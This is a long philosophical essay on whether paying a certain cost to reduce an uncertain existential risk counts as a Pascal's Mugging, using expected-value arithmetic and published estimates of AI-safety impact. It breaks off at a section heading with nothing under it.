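# Is It a Pascal's Mugging to Accept a Certain, Medium-Sized Cost to Reduce an Uncertain Existential Risk?

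## What a Pascal's Mugging is, and the trade it is confused with

A Pascal's Mugging is a choice in which a minuscule probability of an enormous benefit appears to justify a sacrifice, only because the benefit is so large. The name comes from a 2007 thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to cause an absurd number of deaths if he does not get them. Philosophers use it to challenge the idea that a rational person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. People also apply the name more loosely to proposals for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually do so to reject these proposals, on the grounds that the stakes are vast and the benefit is uncertain. Yet some of these proposals would require a certain, substantial sacrifice for a modest but far from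 minuscule chance of averting catastrophe. Whether such an exchange is a Pascal's Mugging depends on a few quantities and on a rule for combining them.

The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which uses the term "expected utility", gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 units whatever the weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take it. If the values are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for walking free and dry and 2 for getting wet, the walker still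 ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected value, by 4.4 to 4. The right choice therefore depends on how much worse getting wet is than carrying an umbrella.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. The mugger's trick depends on unbounded value.

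### The two original muggers

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows are Knuth's notation for numbers too large for ordinary exponents. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers tall, each the exponent of the one below it. Writing out even that number in digits would take more atoms than the known universe contains.

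Yudkowsky argues that a standard way of assigning probabilities does not support the natural reply to the mugger, which is that so extreme a claim deserves a correspondingly tiny probability. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the probability. Magic powers from outside the world take many bits to specify, so the threat starts with an extremely low probability. The number of victims lowers it only slightly more, because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. If the story of the powers takes m bits and the number N takes k more, the expected loss is N × 2^−(m+k), and a number that k bits can describe can be vastly larger than 2^(m+k). Even if the probability had as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible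 has letters, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

A reader of the post objected that refusing to pay might be as likely to save the people as to doom them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. At these stakes, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to determine whether to pay. Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence built to reason this way, because it would lack the human impulse to dismiss the mugger as absurd. He offered no solution, but wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

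Insisting on a probability as small as the number is large also has a drawback. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, pointed out that someone who does so must apparently go on disbelieving the stranger even after he snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the case into a dialogue, with smaller numbers and a promise in place of the threat. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a multiple of its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger will keep his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver, and that he probably does not own 20,000 livres.

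The mugger gets round the answer by claiming magical powers to provide any finite amount of happiness, and by asking for a probability before he names the amount. Pascal puts the chance that the powers exist at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger both has them and will honour any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair deal, since its expected value is 10^16 × 10^−16 = 1 day. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days, 99 more than the wallet is worth. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

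He has agreed to two things that a more careful victim might not. First, he values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit, no aversion to risk and no discount for delay. Second, he gives the same probability for every promise the mugger might make. If he had kept to his earlier answer and let the probability fall at least as fast as the promise grew, no offer would have been large enough to persuade him. But Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions of huge numbers is a reason to doubt that he could have done this on principle.

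### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

Pascal's original wager has infinite stakes. As *Pascal's Wager* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, a person who wagers for God gains infinite value if God exists and ends up with some finite value if not. A person who wagers against God ends up with a finite value either way. Since p × ∞ = ∞ for any probability p above zero, the size of p doesn't affect the result.

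Critics of the wager can therefore object to its infinite payoff. Some doubt that infinite value makes sense. Others propose rival gods who reward the opposite conduct, which puts infinite values on both sides, so the comparison breaks down. These replies do not work against Bostrom's mugger, who assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite payoffs with unequal probabilities leave one side with the higher expected value. The probability does count in a mugging, but the mugger names a payoff large enough to make up for a low one.

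### The other trade

In the same passage, Pascal made the more defensible observation that in gambling "every player stakes a certainty to gain an uncertainty". This is not irrational when the stakes and prizes are finite. Accepting a sure loss to make a catastrophe less likely is an ordinary bet of this kind.

Three quantities describe it. C is the certain cost, the loss that follows from the choice whether or not the catastrophe would have come. V is the loss if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as C. The third, q, is the net risk reduction: the chance that the act prevents the catastrophe minus the chance that it causes it. The expected benefit is q × V, and plain expected value favours the act when

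qV > C.

Dividing by V gives the break-even probability, C/V. If the act lowers the risk by more than that, the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

The formula applies to the umbrella example, with rain as the catastrophe. In the first version, carrying the umbrella takes away 5 of the 10 units that a dry walk without it is worth, and getting wet would take away all 10. The break-even probability is therefore 5/10, so a 0.6 chance of rain justifies carrying the umbrella. In the second version, carrying it takes away 4 units and getting wet would take away 6, which raises the break-even probability to two thirds, and the same forecast no longer justifies carrying it.

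Two invented cases show the difference between this trade and a mugging. In one, a mugger asks for a wallet and offers a 10^−20 chance of saving 10^40 lives. In the other, a world of 8 billion people considers a programme that would lower the risk of human extinction from 3% to 2%. The programme is certain to do harm equivalent to the loss of 8 million lives, whether through deaths, lost income or delayed medicines. Its net risk reduction of one percentage point saves 0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million present lives in expectation, ten times the harm. The programme would break even with a reduction of 8 million / 8 billion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

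| | The mugger | The programme |
|---|---|---|
| Certain cost | a wallet | the equivalent of 8 million lives |
| Net risk reduction (for the mugger, the chance that paying works) | 10^−20 | 0.01 |
| Payoff if it works | 10^40 lives | 8 billion lives |
| Expected benefit | 10^20 lives | 80 million lives |
| Break-even probability | below 10^−40 | 0.001 |
| Source of the claim | the man who gets the wallet | an estimate whose evidence others can examine |

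Expected value by itself does not separate the two. By that measure the mugger's offer is better by a factor of more than a trillion, and he asks for far less. They differ in how much error in the probabilities it would take to change the decision. Suppose both probabilities are too high by a factor of 100. The mugger still offers 10^18 lives in expectation, but the programme now saves only 800,000 at a cost of 8 million, so anyone who follows the rule turns it down. Ordinary evidence about the risk, or about how well the programme works, can therefore reverse the verdict on the programme, whereas the mugger's probability would have to be too high by a factor of more than 10^20 to reverse the verdict on his offer.

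The programme involves a much larger sacrifice than the mugging. In the original puzzle, the victim would lose only a wallet and could easily afford it. The programme's sacrifice is equivalent to one life in every thousand. A person may well hesitate over that, and may have moral reasons that no expected-value calculation captures, but this is a different objection from saying that the probability is too small to take seriously.

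The last row of the table needs a qualification. The mugger profits from his claim, offers only his word for it, and could just as easily have named any other number. But the programme's 3% and 2% are simply assumed for the example. In a real case someone has to estimate these figures, and the estimate may still be poor even if others can examine it.

### Why people confuse the two, and the two errors that result

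Both trades give up something certain for something vast but uncertain, and they can sound the same in conversation. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) brings back Bostrom's mugger with a new argument. The mugger says that the Earth will stay habitable for around a billion years and could support a billion people on average, so some ten quadrillion people may yet exist, and Pascal is about to prevent their lives. The mugger no longer needs to invoke magic to reach a large number, because the literature on the human future already contains one. But the size of that number doesn't establish how probable it is that Pascal's decision will affect those people.

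People often use the name for an objection to the probabilities as well. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, a post critical of people who warn of catastrophe from artificial intelligence, complains that their claims are rank speculation and that equally plausible stories point the other way, since AI might bring about a utopia worth hurrying towards. If that is right, nobody knows whether q is positive, and the case for a costly precaution fails. It would fail just as surely if the stakes were modest, so the objection is about evidence and direction and should be answered on those terms.

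Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, traced a cruder confusion step by step. His example was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Someone remarks that, if it works, it might give a person a thousand more years of life, and a listener asks whether that is not a form of Pascal's wager. The listener has noticed a large payoff, has inferred that the argument would go through even if the probability were tiny, and has concluded from this that the probability *is* tiny. The last step does not follow. How much an outcome is worth and how likely it is are separate matters, and Yudkowsky thought the flaw in the original wager lay in its minute probability and in the rival gods with opposite payoffs. (He put the chances of cryonics rather high, which a reader need not share in order to accept the point.)

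Paying the mugger is one of two opposite errors possible here. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post pointed out that whoever lets such threats govern his decisions can be controlled by anyone who makes a few unfounded assertions with big enough numbers. Not everyone agrees that paying is an error. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, records the view that one should pay if the calculation favors it, because human intuitions about such numbers are unreliable. It also records proposals to revise the rule for tiny probabilities.

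The other error is to dismiss a risk of 1% or 10% by calling it a mugging. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* describes readers who dismissed a claimed 10% chance that insects feel intense pain in this way, and points out that by the same standard Russian roulette would be fine if the gun had enough chambers. (The post wrongly has the mugger promise infinite utility, which belongs to the wager.) *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what people who work on AI safety said when its writer asked them how likely human extinction was within a decade. They answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them gave a probability like one in a sextillion and argued that the size of the future made up for it. The writer thinks their figures are too high and would say perhaps 1%, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail. One may dispute every one of these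 estimates, but they are all probabilities of a familiar size, and disputing them means looking at the evidence for them.

The boundary between "small" and "minuscule" is less clear. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Lewis (2022) says he has heard people call their own work a case of Pascal's wager because they put the risk at one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. He replies that if a risk is some orders of magnitude lower, the work is that much less promising and should rank lower, but it shouldn't be dismissed unexamined. He suggests that 10^−10 may reasonably count as Pascalian and leaves the exact boundary open. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, an October 2025 post, found comparatively little discussion of any principled threshold. The two running examples fall well outside the disputed range, one on each side, so the lack of a clear boundary does not affect them.

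A high risk of catastrophe can mislead, because a 10% risk of extinction does not give anyone a 10% chance of preventing it. A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, who works in AI safety, gave what is probably the best version of the mugging charge, which is that the risk may be far from tiny while one person's influence over it is vanishingly small. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, reported that most people in the field disagree and think their chances of affecting the outcome are "entirely macroscopic". This disagreement is about q, and the baseline risk alone cannot resolve it.

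Someone facing a real proposal of this kind does best to begin with these questions. How likely is the sacrifice to make the difference between catastrophe and safety? Where did that estimate come from, and could new information change it by orders of magnitude? Does the benefit still outweigh the loss without counting astronomical numbers of future people? If the probability turns out to be minuscule, should one follow expected value at all? If it is moderate, is that chance of preventing catastrophe worth a certain loss to somebody?

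## Finding the probability that the sacrifice makes the difference

An offer to prevent a catastrophe can be a mugging even when the catastrophe is likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, shows this with a story. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe.) At the end of time, God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger claims that he can make the coin land heads and offers to do it in exchange for his victim's wallet. The victim thinks there is a "1 in a bajillion" chance that he can, so the stranger mentions that the fates of ten bajillion people depend on the coin. The victim says that this sounds like a Pascal's Mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

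The 50% is the baseline risk, and paying the stranger hardly changes it. Handing over the wallet makes the difference only if he has the power he claims and the coin would otherwise have landed tails. If N stands for a bajillion, the chance of that is 1/N × 1/2, or 1/(2N). With 10N people at stake, the expected number saved from hell is five. On expected value, that easily justifies giving up a wallet, so the case has exactly the same structure as the original puzzle. Paying the stranger would be no more reasonable if the 50% risk came from an asteroid that might hit the Earth instead of from God.

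The baseline risk is an upper limit on a person's chance of preventing a catastrophe, because a person can only prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. It doesn't determine how far below that limit a given person's chance is.

The stranger's offer is also simpler than most real ones, because his magic either fixes the coin or does nothing. A reader of Thornley's post objected that work on AI safety carries a small chance of causing the catastrophe along with a small chance of averting it. Most people in the field, this reader thought, believe that some respected projects make matters worse, and disagree about which ones. A reply in the discussion accepted the correction. It is the reason for defining q as a net figure. Let r be the baseline risk, s the chance that the act succeeds if the catastrophe would otherwise come, and h the chance that it backfires if all would otherwise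 have been well. Then

q = r × s − (1 − r) × h.

Suppose that r is 10%, s is 1% and h is 0.1%. Although s is ten times h, it applies only to the 10% of cases in which the catastrophe would otherwise happen, while h applies to the other 90%, so q is only 0.001 − 0.0009 = 0.0001. If r were 3% instead, q would be negative, and the act would raise the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. When q is negative, larger stakes make the act worse.

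### Building the number as a chain

Nobody can observe q directly, so people usually estimate it by listing the steps that lead from the sacrifice to averting the catastrophe. They give each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities together.

Yudkowsky once went through a chain of this kind in an online argument, using a talk that his opponent had offered as an example of Pascal's wager. The speaker put the probability that people eventually build advanced AI at 80%, that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards at 80%, that people manage the safeguards at 40%, and that current work is the reason they manage at 30%. The product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768, or about 7.7%. Yudkowsky did not accept every link, but he thought a 7% chance of a large payoff was a perfectly normal reason to act, like the chances people take when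 they start internet companies.

The two disagreed most about the last link. Yudkowsky thought 30% was arguably too low, because even if his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed and somebody else solved the problem, the institute's work would probably have contributed to that success. His opponent answered that a donor should instead estimate the probability that humanity survives if the organisation gets the money and dies if it does not, and that hardly any donor could be 30% confident of that about the one organisation they happened to choose.

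The opponent is right that the number has to measure the probability that the sacrifice makes the difference. If two lifeguards reach a drowning man together and either could have saved him alone, both contributed to the rescue, but neither made the difference. The talk's 7.7% may be a fair estimate for all current work, but a donor also has to estimate whether someone else would have given the money anyway, how much more work the gift pays for, and how much that work improves the odds. A gift that only replaces another donor's has no chance of making the difference. If a gift pays for a thousandth of the work and the odds improve in proportion, the donor's chance is about 0.0077%, or 1 in 13,000.

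Wiblin's 2015 post on AI safety included the extra links in the calculation. He described someone who believes there is a 10% chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier. This person also thinks a team of five, working on it for their whole careers, would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. The team then has a 0.1 × 0.003 = 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Wiblin noted that five people would have increased the effort at the time by 20%, so a gain of one part in a hundred does not seem excessive. He offered these figures as an example of what someone might believe, and was happy for readers to call them over-optimistic.

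He also listed four possibilities: the problem doesn't exist, it is fairly easy to solve, it is a close call, or it is almost impossible to solve. Extra work almost never makes the difference unless the problem is a close call, so someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain should expect to achieve about as little as someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible. This is another reason a high baseline risk is a poor guide to q.

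Thornley thinks an ordinary individual's chance of making the difference is high enough, because nobody is more than about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will make the decisions. This shows that an individual's influence could reach them, but it would have to pass through every acquaintance on the way. If each of the four has a 1 in 100 chance of passing it on, the chance that it arrives is 1 in 100 million.

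### The person, the organisation and the society

Many disagreements about whether something is a mugging arise because people don't specify who is choosing. If a million contributors jointly cut a risk by one percentage point, each accounts on average for 0.01 / 1,000,000 = 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million. The effort as a whole has a 1 in 100 chance of averting the catastrophe, and a typical contributor has a 1 in 100 million chance. Expected value gives the same answer on either description, provided that the benefit and the cost belong to the same chooser. It is a mistake to weigh the whole society's percentage point against one person's cost. If the programme in the earlier table is divided among a million people, each person's share is 80 lives saved in expectation at a cost equivalent to 8, which is still ten to one.

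A commenter on Thornley's post said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what society, or the United States, should do. They assume that a government could reduce the risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for the world or the American government, but he thought a similar assumption about an individual considering a career change was "way too doubtful to leave implicit".

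Dividing the total by the number of contributors gives only a rough estimate. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that this average overstates what one more person adds, because 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* accounts for this with a model in which the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. A "microdoom" is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If 350 people work on AI safety and an ideal workforce of 100,000 could reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, one additional career averts 49 microdooms, or about 1 in 20,000. The curve 0.2 × ln n / ln 100,000, where n is the number of people, reproduces that figure. On the same curve, the last person to join a workforce of 100,000 would avert only about 0.17 microdooms, or 1 in 6 million.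 The post describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and they assume a risk from AI above 20%.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a cautious estimate and a median one. In the cautious case, 10,000 researchers together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, or 10^−8 per researcher. In the median case, 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%, or 10^−5 per researcher. The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Both are averages, so they probably overstate how much a new researcher would contribute.

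In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the philosopher Kosonen (2022) estimates the chance that a donation makes the difference. She adopts an estimate that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century and that $1 billion of safety spending would remove at least a hundredth of that risk, a reduction of at least 1 in 100,000. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of making the difference. She puts the chance at 1 in 50 trillion if the same sum is spent on preventing pandemics, and 1 in 33,000 trillion if it is spent on asteroid detection.

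| Chooser | Chance of making the difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Donor giving $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Kosonen |
| One researcher, cautious case | 1 in 100 million | *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* |
| One researcher, median case | 1 in 100,000 | *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* |
| One additional career | 1 in 20,000 | *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* |
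| One member of a team of five | 1 in 17,000 | Wiblin's example |
| Funder spending $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | Kosonen |
| All current work together | 1 in 13 | the talk that Yudkowsky discussed |

These figures are hard to reconcile. Employing a researcher for forty years at $100,000 a year costs $4 million, which at Kosonen's rate buys about a 1 in 25 million chance of making the difference. That is close to the cautious case and less than a thousandth of the estimate for an additional career. Kosonen calls her own figure conservative, and much of the gap comes from the assumed baseline risk, which is 0.1% in her calculation and above 20% in the microdoom model. Even so, people who take the problem seriously put one person's chance of making the difference on either side of one in a million.

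Yudkowsky denies that a tiny share alone makes something a mugging. In the same online argument, he wrote that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each added unit of work or money has only a small probability of making the difference. He would call it Pascal's wager only if the whole route to safety had a tiny probability of working and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down the discussion. He called it a misguided attempt at modesty to grant that a project matters but argue that one's own part in it is negligible.

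Yudkowsky does expect the route as a whole to have a respectable chance. Before watching the talk, he promised to disown its argument if it offered no better than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world, a figure his opponent had mentioned. He said he does not take on long-term projects at such odds, though he sometimes avoids doing things because of dangers that small. This is more a standard for picking projects than a definition of a mugging, since he added that at least one effort should have better odds and that someone should start one if none exists.

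Yudkowsky's test and Thornley's agree about the stranger in the alley, because the whole route he offers has a minuscule probability of working. They disagree about the million contributors, whose joint effort has a plausible chance of success but who each have only a tiny chance of making the difference. The opponent can reply with some force that a donor decides only about his own money, so what matters is the probability that his own donation makes the difference. A plausible route does not make every contribution to it worthwhile. But Yudkowsky points out that the contributor's chance of 10^−8 is small because many people share the work. Evidence that the programme doesn't work would lower his chance along with everyone else's, which makes his position quite unlike that of a man relying on a stranger's word.

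### What people already do about small chances

*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues from examples of ordinary prudence. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so Lewis puts the risk on a typical flight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airlines still fly aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer. The latest examples Lewis could find were from the 1990s, and he treats one in a million flights as a comfortable upper limit. Each precaution removes only part of that risk. A pilot who skipped the pre-take-off briefing would very probably land safely, yet nobody thinks that conscientious pilots are victims of a Pascal's mugging. People also admire careful building inspectors, though collapses may be as rare as one per million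 structures per year.

Lewis proposes a deliberately cautious threshold of one in a million. He thinks it is inappropriate to call a sacrifice a Pascal's mugging if its probability of making the difference is at least that high. He makes no claim about lower probabilities, and allows that one as small as 10^−60 may call for a different approach.

Some of his own examples fall below the line. He puts the baseline risk of a planet-killing asteroid at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, so the chance that a particular telescope makes the difference is even smaller. Voting in a large election also falls below it. Early estimates put the chance of casting the decisive vote among n voters at between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the election is, which is less than one in a million when there are more than 10 million voters. If these activities are sensible, either the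 line is too high or it should not apply to each person's act separately.

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, had already defended voting against philosophers who held that a utilitarian should ignore tiny chances. He used an estimate of 1 in 100 million for the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans, so the number of people affected roughly offsets the small chance of deciding the election. If the better candidate would bring the average American a net benefit of B, the expected benefit of a vote is B × 200 million / 100 million = 2B. Voting is then worthwhile if B is more than half the burden of voting.

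In this example, the chance of making the difference falls about as fast as the number of people grows, so naming a bigger country does not make the expected benefit arbitrarily large. A mugger, by contrast, can name any payoff. Parfit also allowed that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death, but few would say the same of a nuclear engineer who worried about an equal risk of killing a million people. He distinguished tiny chances from tiny benefits, such as a single drop of water for each of many wounded men. One can plausibly say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, though he thought this mistaken, but one cannot plausibly say that a tiny chance is no chance.

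Political campaigning is a better comparison than voting. People may vote because a democracy needs most of its citizens to take part, or because vote totals influence policy even when no single vote decides who wins, but few people volunteer for a campaign to keep up a norm. In a 2012 post, *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either*, Wiblin put the chance that one volunteer swings an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort, but he had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering merely for combining a low probability with a high payoff. He guessed that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to averting a global catastrophe would have a chance of making the difference only one or two orders of magnitude lower.

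That would put the probability between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. Three years later, he gave the example of a safety researcher whose chance was 1 in 17,000, which is about 60 to 60,000 times higher. He did not contradict himself, since the later figure was an illustration and concerned only AI. But a comparison with elections can't replace an estimate, because it doesn't show where in this range a real project lies.

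Lewis anticipates the objection that common practice may be unreasonable. Perhaps airlines spend too much on safety, or people put too much effort into politics. If so, he says, the reason is that the costs exceed the expected benefits, and one has to do the sum to find that out. I think his examples are most useful for showing this. They give no exact threshold, but they show that people who refuse in principle to consider a 1 in 100,000 chance would have to give up much of what they now regard as ordinary care.

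### The slicing problem

Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities faces the difficulty that the same risk can fall above or below it, depending on the period over which the risk is measured. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* gives an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century as an example. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the same risk is roughly 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, a person must take this risk seriously if they assess it by the century, but may always ignore it if they assess it minute by minute.

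Lewis makes the same point about crossing the road. He uses British figures of around 2,000 injuries a year, 70 million people and one crossing a day, and assumes that not looking multiplies the danger by 100. He estimates that a single careless crossing carries a risk of about 8 in a million. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in 100,000 could therefore decide each day not to look, but over sixty years this would give them about a one in six chance of serious injury.

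People can divide a risk by its possible outcomes as well as by time. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Smith considers whether to drill into a wall in a district where one house in 10,000 has asbestos in the walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. Suppose that he ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 15,000. If he lists blue dust and brown dust separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so he may drill. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is 1 in 10,000 and he has to consider it. Always choosing the finest description doesn't solve the problem, because he could distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact quantity of plaster and wood released, until they all fell below the threshold and he had nothing left to calculate with. Expected value stays the same however finely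 he divides the outcomes, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole.

Wiblin's 2012 post applies the problem to groups of people. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below a threshold, it could turn out that one person with probability x of an enormous payoff should leave a project alone, but a group of 100 with a probability of about 100x should go ahead with it. He found this too odd to accept.

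Lewis saw this problem and relaxed his criterion. An act is now not a Pascal's mugging if its chance of making the difference is at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the case. This handles the cases above well. The century meets the threshold, although the minute does not. A lifetime of crossings, "asbestos dust" and the joint effort of the million contributors also meet it.

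Adding up many people's payments doesn't justify paying the mugger. If a trillion people each hand him a wallet, he is no more likely to be able to deliver than if one person does, because he either has magic powers or doesn't. Kosonen makes this point with a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of victims, whose chances are not independent, so adding more victims does not raise the probability. A commenter on the coin story imagined a different bargain, in which a vast number of payments, each with a tiny effect, would together guarantee heads. Those payments do add up, and it would plainly be foolish for everyone to refuse and go to hell because each payment alone looked like a mugging.

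The weak point of the repair is the word "reasonable". Anyone who may pool any number of independent chances can raise almost any probability above the threshold. Given 10^20 unrelated strangers, each with an independent chance of 10^−20 of telling the truth, the chance that at least one is telling the truth is about 63%. One sensible restriction would be to pool only choices that a single decision could settle together, such as those covered by a pedestrian's habit, an airline's procedures or a government's budget. With that restriction, the repair works for institutions and for one person over time, but it works less well for a million strangers who cannot decide together.

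### When nobody's act matters much but everybody's does

Kosonen offers a philosophical argument that applies to these strangers. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems are under separate control, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to launch, and if enough of them try, one will probably succeed. Suppose each operator treats chances below some threshold as zero. Each then sees a small cost and no benefit, so correctly following the rule leads all of them not to launch, and the asteroid hits, which is the outcome they all most wanted to avoid.

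Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores tiny chances must at least consider whether the group's chance is large enough to matter. If this requirement is plausible, donors can't justify ignoring existential risk because each one's chance of making the difference is tiny, since their chance as a group is much larger. If the requirement is implausible, so is ignoring tiny chances, which leads to the asteroid disaster.

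She considers several grounds for the requirement. A group's reasons to act may also be reasons for its members. A person may have a reason to help bring about a result even when his help will not affect whether it happens. Rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, would presumably favour a rule of launching. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good an outcome one should expect on learning that one has chosen them, may also support launching, because an operator who launches has some evidence that others who think the same way will launch too.

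Each of these grounds has problems. The evidence about others may be weak, and we have to decide whether to count the choices of people now alive, future generations, or perhaps even distant aliens. The requirement also makes the right act depend on whether remote strangers face the same choice. In a discussion of *Summary Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a post about Kosonen's argument, a commenter asked why he should care about a collective probability at all. He reasoned that an act utilitarian like him compares the options open to him, and he can't choose what everybody does together.

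This disagreement matters much less to people who follow plain expected value, because they never treat the tiny chance as zero. An operator who reasons this way launches whenever the chance of making the difference, multiplied by the loss at stake, exceeds the sacrifice. But that chance depends on what the other operators do. Suppose, for illustration, that each defence has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping an asteroid that would otherwise kill 8 billion people. If only one operator launches, the launch saves 40,000 lives in expectation. If a million defences launch, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. The last of the million makes the difference only if it succeeds and all the others miss. The chance of that is about 1 in 30 million, which still saves around 270 lives in expectation. After ten million launches, at least one is almost certain to succeed, so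 another launch adds practically nothing.

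## Checking how the probability was arrived at

The 1 in 200,000 chance of each asteroid defence is invented. In a real decision, someone has to estimate the probability, and two people can reach the same estimate with very different support for it.

A probability estimate is robust if new information is unlikely to shift it by orders of magnitude, and a very small estimate can be more robust than a much larger one. An estimate of one in a trillion may rest on decades of astronomy and hardly change with further research, while an estimate of 1% may be a guess about a technology that does not exist yet, which a year of research could move to 10% or to one in 100,000.

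Poor support does not by itself make a probability low. Suppose someone thinks a programme is equally likely to cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points or by nothing. An expected-value calculation uses the average, one percentage point, as the net risk reduction, just as it would for a programme with a well-established effect of that size. But a poorly supported estimate is often a reason to investigate before paying for the programme. The programme in the first table costs the equivalent of 8 million lives. A study that settled whether it works would have a 50% chance of avoiding that cost, so it would be worth up to 4 million lives in expectation if waiting did no harm.

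A commenter on Lewis's post about small probabilities proposed that a tiny chance is Pascalian when the evidence for it is poor. He imagined a new asteroid-tracking programme with a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, estimated from statistical models built on extensive observation. He would accept that figure, but he wrote that the probabilities in a mugging are "more or less made up" and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On his view, a gamble is not a Pascal's mugging if its probability is not ridiculously small, or if the evidence for that probability is robust.

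Lewis shared the intuition but preferred to account for the doubt in the probability itself. Someone who finds warnings about AI outlandish should lower their estimate, by orders of magnitude if necessary, and then treat it like any other probability. This avoids counting the same doubt twice, first by lowering the estimate and then by refusing to act on it. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues instead that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning, even after making every adjustment. That extra hesitation is an attitude to unknown odds, which a plain expected value calculation does not include.

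Lewis doesn't specify how far to lower the probability. A fixed discount won't stop a mugger, who can promise more, so the discount has to grow with the amount promised.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

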